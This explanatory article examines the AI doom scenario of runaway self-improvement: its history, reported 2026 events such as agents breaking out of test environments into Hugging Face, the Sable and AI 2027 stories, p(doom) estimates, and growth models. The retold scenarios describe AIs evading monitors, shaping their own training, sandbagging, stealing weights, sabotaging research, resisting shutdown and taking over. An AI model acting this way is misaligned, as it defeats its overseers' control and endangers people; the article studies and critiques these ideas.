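# The "digital rapture": the AI doom scenario of runaway self-improvement, and the charge that it is marketing

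## Where the scenario comes from and why it returned to the news in 2026

The AI doom scenario is a prediction about how artificial intelligence could end human life. An AI system becomes good enough at AI research to build a better AI, which builds a better one still, and each round comes faster than the last. The resulting system pursues goals that nobody chose, humans can no longer correct or stop it, and everyone dies.

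Writers on the subject call the chain recursive self-improvement and its product a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. If the process speeds up greatly, they call it an intelligence explosion.

People who give this outcome a substantial chance are called "doomers", mostly by others. The word is older than the AI debate. In the 2000s, people on internet forums about oil depletion used it for those who expected industrial society to collapse. By 2026, journalists used it routinely. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) applied it to a resignation at the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, CEO of the chip maker Nvidia, had "railed against AI doomerism" while warning policymakers against "science fiction" fears.

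People given the label often reject it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "the word doom is kind of silly". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that critics met his company's warnings with charges of hype and "doomerism". Eight months earlier he had criticised doomerism himself, placing its peak in 2023 and 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026).

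"Digital rapture" is a rarer and more pointed phrase. In the teaching of some Protestant churches, the rapture is the moment near the end of the world when Christ lifts the faithful up from the earth. Critics who borrow the word mean that belief in superintelligence is a religion expressed in technical terms. In 2012, James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel used *Digital Rapture* as the title of an anthology of science fiction about the singularity. Futurists use that term for the point at which machine progress outruns human understanding. It is unclear who coined the phrase "digital rapture".

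### Models, training, agents and alignment

The AI models in this debate are mostly large language models. Such a model is a set of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, plus a fixed recipe for combining those numbers with an input. The input is text split into fragments, and the output is a probability for each fragment that could come next. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating until it has produced a sentence, an essay or a computer program.

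The numbers in a model start out random, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, a computer feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the fragment that came next, and nudges the numbers to improve the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments. Later they set the model tasks, score its attempts, and nudge the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers therefore choose the data and the scoring, but they have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

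An agent is a model that a program uses to pursue a goal. The computer scientist Cal Newport, a critic of the 2026 warnings, describes that program as an ordinary one running in a loop. It sends the model a description of the goal and the current situation and prompts it for the next step. The program then carries out whatever step the model returns, records the result, and repeats. A step might be a web search, a line of code or a command to another computer, which is how a model that predicts text can act on the world.

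Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and a misaligned AI is one that pursues other goals. No developer has a dependable method for doing this. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

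### From 1965 to 2025

The core of the scenario dates to at least 1965, when I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

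Good described the mechanism but mentioned the danger only in a subordinate clause. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not a doomer then. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. The writer James Barrat later reported that by 1998 Good suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

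Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, gave the idea its popular name, the singularity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used the word in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In mathematics the word can describe a quantity that reaches infinity in finite time, but Vinge, in a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, had the centre of a black hole in mind. He argued that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history passes a point beyond which nobody living before it can predict anything.

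In his sceptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman places the "true origin" of the extinction warning in that 1983 piece. This gives Vinge too much credit, since Good had described the mechanism eighteen years earlier, and Vinge himself wrote in 1986 that a clean vanishing of the human race seemed very unlikely. His 1993 article "The Coming Technological Singularity" was darker and counted physical extinction among the possible results. He also wrote there that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

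Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, began as an enthusiast. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to bring about superintelligence. Within a few years he had concluded that a powerful mind would not be kind by default, and that someone would have to work out how to make it kind before anybody built one. Good had worried about whether the machine would be docile, and Yudkowsky turned the question of what it would want into a research problem. The best-known version of his argument, from a 2008 book chapter, is that an AI need not hate people to kill them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

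Many of his readers came to call themselves Rationalists, and some went to work at AI companies. In *AI's "No Fate" Future*, the technology columnist M. G. Siegler (2026) traces the present alarm to this movement and, before it, to the Extropians, a 1990s circle that hoped technology would remove human limits, including death. Siegler reasonably advises keeping that background in mind when insiders speak. A researcher who feared superintelligence before joining a laboratory may have had the fear confirmed there, but the fear alone doesn't show that the researcher saw something alarming at work.

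The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Much of the book rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be wise or decent. Instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals would still seek similar means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. These claims allowed Bostrom to argue that AI could be dangerous without assuming that it would be malicious or have any particular goal. The book reached readers in philosophy and the technology industry whom Yudkowsky's online writing had not.

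In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no mechanism, date or probability, and the signatures mattered more than the wording. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Klainerman finds the executives' signatures paradoxical because they are pursuing the technology so aggressively.

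In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares updated the older argument to fit how developers now make AI. They argued that because developers train a model's behaviour instead of programming it, nobody can choose what goals a superintelligence made by anything like present methods would end up with. They called for an international halt. They expect extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence at all, a much stronger claim than the one in the 2023 statement.

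### September 2026

By then the heads of AI companies were using Vinge's vocabulary to describe events already under way. Klainerman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that models had broken out of their test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. That month 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signers later passed 1,300. The statement asked the US government to help develop the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, though some newspapers described it as a call for the slowdown itself. In August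 OpenAI halted training of its newest models for two weeks. On September 6 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post urging "extreme caution" and international coordination.

Two days later, on Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic, which he had thought was the more careful of the two. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to behave responsibly. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade"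 and, anticipating critics' usual reply, that this was "not a marketing stunt". He asked other researchers to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions".

Coxon accused Anthropic of less than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he never called the safety work at either company fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. In his Axios interview the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would end up skipping steps. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) recalled that in February Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, arguing that less careful rivals would take the lead if it paused alone.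 Coxon also said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

The posts spread faster than any earlier warning of the kind. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), reported that they reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported 115 million views on Wednesday, and Klainerman more than 170 million within days. X counts views, not readers, so the number of people was smaller. The reason this thread spread so far is uncertain. Nolan and Lichtenberg both noted that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. The timing may have helped, since on the same day OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

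Another difference, according to Nolan, is that serving employees backed Coxon. "Jacob is correct," wrote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence"; he rated the danger from current models as low. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that concern rises with seniority. These replies make Coxon a credible witness to what people inside Anthropic believe, but they don't show that those beliefs are correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called such vague warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but also called it reckless to ignore them.

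By September 15 a departing employee of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had also posted a farewell warning that AI may kill us all. Siegler joked that such warnings now came every few hours. Senator Bernie Sanders sided with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

The company heads spoke on Saturday, September 12. At ten in the morning Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, chiefly because it was helping to build its successors, and that in the Hugging Face break-in a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had given them. He did not present the essay as an answer to Coxon. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet and do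 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a smaller disaster than extinction.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and he wrote that pacing does not mean halting. First, outside evaluators would work within each company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would prevent this. The third and hardest step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them.

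His rivals agreed within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds AI models and also rents data centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised access for outside evaluators too. That evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed work. Musk had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, although Berkowitz treats his support as a reversal. The four had not yet agreed on what "slow" would mean in practice.

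President Donald Trump rejected this line of thought. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that on Sunday he told reporters "very negative forces" were raising things "that won't happen", and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". He allowed in passing that "we could put guardrails". On Monday he phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles and put him on speaker. Trump told the audience that "the AI will not be taking over the rest of the world" and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

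Scribner (2026) noted in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* that Huang's own remarks that day were more mixed. Huang called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science", but he also praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that any AI company that felt it was "out of control" should pause or pace its work.

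## The scenario step by step and the premises it needs

The warnings of September 2026 gave little detail about how AI would kill anyone, but two works from 2025 describe this in detail. One is the story that fills the middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The other is *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published online. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Both stories end with humanity dead, but they get there by different routes, which helps to show which assumptions the scenario needs.

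### Sable, an AI that escapes

SuperSummary's study guide to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells its story chapter by chapter. A fictional company, Galvanic, has just trained a model called Sable, which has long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic tests Sable overnight on 200,000 chips, giving it a set of hard mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

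Sable's training has rewarded it for seeking knowledge and using resources well, so it spends part of the night improving its own methods of thought. After an hour its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's alarms, built to spot dangerous thoughts in the old form, no longer go off. Sable works out that it could achieve more without its constraints. It has no internet access, but it knows that the next day Galvanic will adjust Sable's numbers to reinforce whatever reasoning led to right answers. So it repeats certain thoughts while solving problems, and the training builds those thoughts into every later copy. Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the passage explaining that a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants".

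Galvanic then sells Sable to other companies. The copies on their networks begin to coordinate, steal the model's weights, and gain control of 2,000 unmonitored chips. Sable then tries to improve itself but fails because it runs into the alignment problem. Retraining would change its goals, and it doesn't understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself by hand. It settles for breaking into Galvanic and replacing the company's next public model with one of its own design.

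Over the following months Sable gathers money, human helpers and access to laboratories, and it sabotages rival AI projects. Then a virus that Sable designed, using a specialised version of itself, escapes from an institute in San Francisco. The virus causes a mild cold and, about a month later, twelve kinds of cancer. Only AI can design the individual cures, so governments and companies hand over every chip they have. Six months after the outbreak a tenth of humanity is dead, and robots soon start taking over the jobs of the dead. Sable doesn't kill everyone yet because it still needs people to keep the machinery running.

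Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings. It rewrites itself, uses the improved version to rewrite itself again, and quickly becomes a superintelligence. It builds molecular factories and then so many fusion reactors that it boils the oceans to cool them. The last humans die, either because it kills them deliberately or as a side effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that only this ending is a prediction and that the rest is illustration. They compare the scenario to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves.

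### *AI 2027*, an AI that people trust

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain deliberately trains AIs to be good at AI research so that it can stay ahead of its American competitors and a Chinese one. The scenario doesn't require an AI to escape. *AI 2027* measures how much the AIs help as a multiplier on the speed at which OpenBrain finds better training methods. The multiplier is 1.5 with Agent-1 in early 2026 and 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 a month later. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which programs better than any human, but the multiplier reaches only 4 because experiments still take computing time. It rises to 10 by June. By September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and OpenBrain makes a year's progress every week.

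Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and its trainers could check its honesty only in narrow areas. It develops drives to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid being switched off, and it quietly sabotages research that might expose its misalignment. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, notices that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as if Agent-4 had been trying to do those tasks badly. OpenBrain's human alignment researchers hear of this and circulate a memo laying out the reasons for concern.

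The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and the Chinese competitor is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins power by giving officials excellent advice. AI 2027 says the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, humans probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027.

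The rest takes two and a half years. Robot factories spread across America and China during an arms race that the AIs on both sides have encouraged. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty, which is really a deal between themselves, and build a joint successor. By 2030 the factories need the land where people live. In the middle of the year the AI releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors.

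Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote a second ending from the same starting point, in which OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and humans stay in control.

The stories differ most in the order of events. In *AI 2027*, self-improvement comes first and produces an AI able to take over, whereas Sable improves itself only after taking over. They also differ in how much the developers are to blame. Galvanic's engineers miss something they had little chance of seeing, but OpenBrain's leaders see the warning and overrule it.

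Both stories rely on an AI whose thoughts humans can't read, since Agent-3 and Agent-4 also reason in numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that if such AIs still reasoned in mostly honest English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". AI in Context, which made a video version of the Sable story, had its Sable reason in ordinary text to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. That makes the AI more familiar, but the storyteller then has to explain why nobody reads the text in time.

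### The changing dates

The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence about the date than the authors had. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match humans generally. Their medians, the dates by which each author thought this was as likely as not to have happened, ranged from 2028 to 2035.

In January 2026 some newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back the date by which AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave the early 2030s for AI that programs on its own and 2034 for superintelligence. It quoted Kokotajlo as writing that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained of "substantial errors" in such coverage.

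Their dates have since moved closer again. They now forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the dates slightly earlier again and estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

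In part of the August forecast, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to spring 2028. The starting figure is the weak part of this calculation. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at four times in an internal survey, while a study by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives 2030. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

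The authors have also graded their earlier predictions. They think their account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well, but that the expected merger of China's AI projects has not happened. They also no longer assume a single dominant company. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. A good record up to 2026 is some reason to take the dates for programming seriously, but it doesn't test the misalignment, the vote or the takeover. Those all come after 2026, and the authors regard that part of the scenario as much less grounded.

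### Five premises

Without the details, the argument common to both stories has five premises:

1. AI will come to do AI research.
2. The resulting feedback will produce superintelligence quickly.
3. The superintelligence's goals will not be those its makers intended.
4. Humans will be unable to stop or correct it.
5. The outcome will be extinction and not something milder.

Experts dispute different links in this chain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three camps. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" accept roughly the whole list, although many predict either extinction or a permanent loss of human power. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" also expect rapid self-improvement, but they think whoever builds superintelligence first will control it and be able to subdue everyone else. Supporters of the "replacement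 doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without ever becoming powerful enough to cause extinction or give its builder such dominance. Klainerman is closest to this camp, since he expects any AI advance that needs a new idea to come from humans for the foreseeable future.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain of the later premises than of takeoff. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably". They compare AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces less than one more. They are much more definite about control. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they argue that a superintelligence would have some other way to act even in a world with secure computers and guarded DNA laboratories. They write that the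 realistic time to stop it "is before it gets created". They also consider it nearly certain that present training methods will produce unintended goals, and that those goals in something so powerful would lead to death.

Kokotajlo and colleagues claim less. They think AI progress during 2027 could plausibly go five times slower or faster than in their story, and they express "a lot of uncertainty" about what goals early systems would have. Humans keep control in one of their two endings, so whether the fourth premise holds depends on a committee's decision.

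They also use chess, but to explain why their uncertainty grows as the story goes on. Guessing the strategy of an AI that outclasses humans, they say, is like predicting a much better player's moves. Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison to say that the result is certain even if the moves are not. Their argument works only if the AI is far stronger than its opponents, wants something incompatible with what they want, and can't be switched off during the game. Those are the second, third and fourth premises, so the comparison can't serve as evidence for them.

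Some of the premises could be weaker and the scenario would still end with everyone dead. Humans build Sable, and it takes control before it can improve itself at all, so the story doesn't need AI to do AI research until very late. Superintelligence doesn't strictly have to arrive quickly either, since one that took fifty years to arrive could still have the wrong goals and be unstoppable. But slow progress would give people time to find misaligned models, repair them and pass laws, which would make both unintended goals and a permanent loss of control less likely.

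The scenario needs a premise about the AI's goals, but only that the AI cares too little about human survival. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, object that developers' inability to see how a model works does not prove that the model has a strategy of its own. They are right, so the premise needs evidence about how trained models behave.

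The scenario also works with a weaker premise than "unable to stop it", which is that people do not stop it in time. In *AI 2027*, people could probably still switch Agent-5 off in December 2027, but nobody in charge tries.

The scenario ends in extinction only if the last premise holds. In *AI 2027*, humans lose control about two and a half years before they die, and they spend much of that time rich and in good health. The AI kills them for a separate reason, which is that they occupy land it wants. Without that reason, the scenario ends with humans permanently subject to machines, which would still be a catastrophe.

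### Multiplying the premises

Because the argument is a chain, its probability is a product. The chance that all five premises hold is

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4).

If each factor is 0.95, the result is 77 percent. If each is 0.8, it is 33 percent, and if each is 0.5, it is 3 percent. Someone who finds every step likely, at 0.8, should therefore think the chain will probably break somewhere. Small differences in confidence about each step become much larger differences in confidence about the conclusion.

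The best-known attempt to do this carefully is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2021 report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith set a deadline of 2070 and gave six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at tasks that confer power: 65 percent.
- People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80 percent.
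- Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40 percent.
- Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage: 65 percent.
- This grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith's claim is broader than the doom scenario because it includes no intelligence explosion and its last step covers a permanent loss of power as well as extinction. The total is also sensitive to its inputs, and raising the two 40 percent figures to 60 brings it to about 12 percent. A reader who now considers the first two steps settled would get about 10 percent. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to above 10 percent in 2022.

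Yudkowsky thinks this kind of exercise reliably produces probabilities that are too low, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people who divide an event into stages don't really imagine the earlier stages having happened when they estimate the later ones. They are also reluctant to assign probabilities close to 100 percent, and they forget that the event could happen in a way they didn't list. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each about 50 percent, and arrived at 2 percent. Soares made a similar objection to Carlsmith's report.

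The point about imagining earlier stages has a mathematical basis. Suppose a person considers two views equally likely, one that gives every premise a probability of 0.95 and one that gives every premise 0.5. Averaging the two gives 0.725 for each premise, and multiplying five of those gives 20 percent. Multiplying the five premises within each view first gives 77 percent and 3 percent, and the average of those, 40 percent, is the correct answer. The first method is wrong because each premise that comes true is evidence for the 0.95 view, and so should raise the estimates for the premises after it.

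Yudkowsky's objection shows how a careless person can get too low a number, but it doesn't show that Carlsmith did. Carlsmith's probabilities were conditional, so a critic has to say which of them is wrong and why. It is just as easy to get too high a number by listing five things that must all go right for humanity to survive, giving each 80 percent, and concluding that doom has a probability of 67 percent. Listing many ways to die and few ways to be rescued also gives a high number. Carlsmith's 5 percent is best read as a record of his doubts in 2021, mainly about how difficult alignment would be and whether a failure would spread to the whole world. Because he gave a probability for each step as well as a total, critics can dispute those doubts directly.

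### What people mean by p(doom)

Most published estimates give only an overall probability. People in the field call this a person's p(doom), the probability they give that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The estimates often can't be compared because the events and deadlines they cover vary so much.

Evan Hubinger's figure of above 10 percent is among the more precise because it covers a single decade and refers only to AI killing everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. Earlier that year, he had explained that his own impression was above 50 percent, but that he lowered his public estimate because other experts were less worried. Neither man has published a model that produces his figure.

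Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which can include many outcomes besides extinction. Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate of 70 percent was for AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity.

Commentators usually put Yudkowsky's p(doom) above 95 percent. He claims that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies. Someone could fully accept this conditional claim and still have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky has not expected that. In a 2022 post, published on April 1 and ostensibly a joke, he wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). His near-certainty comes from the argument about goals and control,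 not from multiplying the probabilities of separate stages.

At the other end, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk below 0.01 percent, lower than the risk of an asteroid wiping us out. He rejects the third premise because he expects engineers to build safe objectives into such systems. Klainerman gives no number but says it is irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone.

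The best-known survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, dates from late 2023 and had 2,778 respondents. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane report that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent in most versions of the question and 10 percent in one. Only one version set a time limit, of a hundred years, and the questions combined extinction with a permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey shows that the worry was common among researchers well before the events of 2026, but not that they had reasoned their way to their estimates. People who study neural networks also aren't necessarily good at forecasting what societies will do with them.

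"Superforecasters", people with a record of good forecasting, gave much lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, against 3 percent for the AI experts who took part. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but hardly changed their estimates. However, the superforecasters built their records on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

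The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these figures. There are no similar past events from which to calculate a rate, and no tested theory from which to derive one. They are right that the difference between one expert's 10 percent and another's 20 carries almost no information. But the same lack of evidence counts against LeCun's 0.01 percent, and a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide how much risk to accept.

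## Whether self-improvement could run away

The second premise of the doom scenario is that once AI does AI research, the feedback will quickly produce superintelligence. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. But the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument also depends on each new machine being able to design a better one.

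Even if each machine builds a better one, capability may not run away. Suppose the first machine has a capability of 1, the second adds a half, the third adds a quarter, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before it, but none reaches 2. Good's conclusion therefore depends on how large each gain is and how long it takes, and his argument covers neither. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general point, "The existence of a feedback structure supplies no growth law by itself."

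### The growth equation

Researchers usually start from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the speed at which capability, A, increases. On the right, the constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r describes how much faster a more capable AI improves. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement. If r is 0.5, doubling capability makes improvement 1.4 times as fast, and if r is 1.5, 2.8 times as fast.

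These differences have large effects over time. With k and the starting capability both set to 1, the equation gives these values:

| r | A at time 1 | A at time 1.9 | A at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | none: A reaches infinity at time 2 |

The doubling times explain the last row. When r is 1, every doubling of capability takes the same time, so growth is exponential. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so growth continues but keeps slowing. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes only about 0.7 times as long as the last. The first takes 0.59 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, and infinitely many doublings take exactly 2 units in total.

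This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to become infinitely capable. An equation like this can fit well for a while and then fail when something it leaves out, such as a physical limit, begins to matter. People who use it to argue for an explosion mean that it might fit over a very large range of capability before it fails.

### Where the exponent comes from

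The equation doesn't explain why r should have any particular value. For that, researchers borrow a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols describe what holds research back.

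The first, λ (lambda), reflects how much researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. In practice, λ is usually below 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. At 0.6, doubling the workforce increases progress by only about 50%.

The second, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so the same effort later brings a smaller percentage improvement.

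With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero means that percentage growth slows down. The feedback loop appears when AI replaces the researchers. Ord follows a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues in letting A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the number of AI researchers that a given amount of computing power can run. The research workforce is then computing power, C, multiplied by A. Substituting C × A for L in Jones's equation gives

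dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, and this becomes the original growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β.

So r is above 1 if λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the workforce doubles, which multiplies research progress by 1.52. The remaining ideas are harder to find, which multiplies percentage growth by 0.71. Together, these effects make growth about 7 percent faster, and r is 1.1. If β were 0.7 instead, each doubling would make growth about 7 percent slower, and progress would keep slowing.

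Many other papers use the letter r for a different quantity, λ divided by β. This is the return to research, the number of times technology doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Both quantities cross 1 where λ equals β, but they differ elsewhere. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, Ord's r is 1.3 and the return is 2. The published estimates below are all of the return to research.

This derivation describes an AI workforce that grows in number, whereas Good was writing about machines that become more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, because AIs could also use their research time to make themselves smarter. But a larger workforce would be a poor substitute for a more intelligent one if numbers can't make up for ability. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, write that infinitely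 many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

### Fast growth without infinity

In the growth equation, any r above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. Ord shows that accelerating growth doesn't always do this, because the result depends on the form of the equation. Suppose the speed of improvement is A multiplied by the logarithm of A. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes slightly more as the community around them grows. Starting from 2, capability would be about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3. It grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date.

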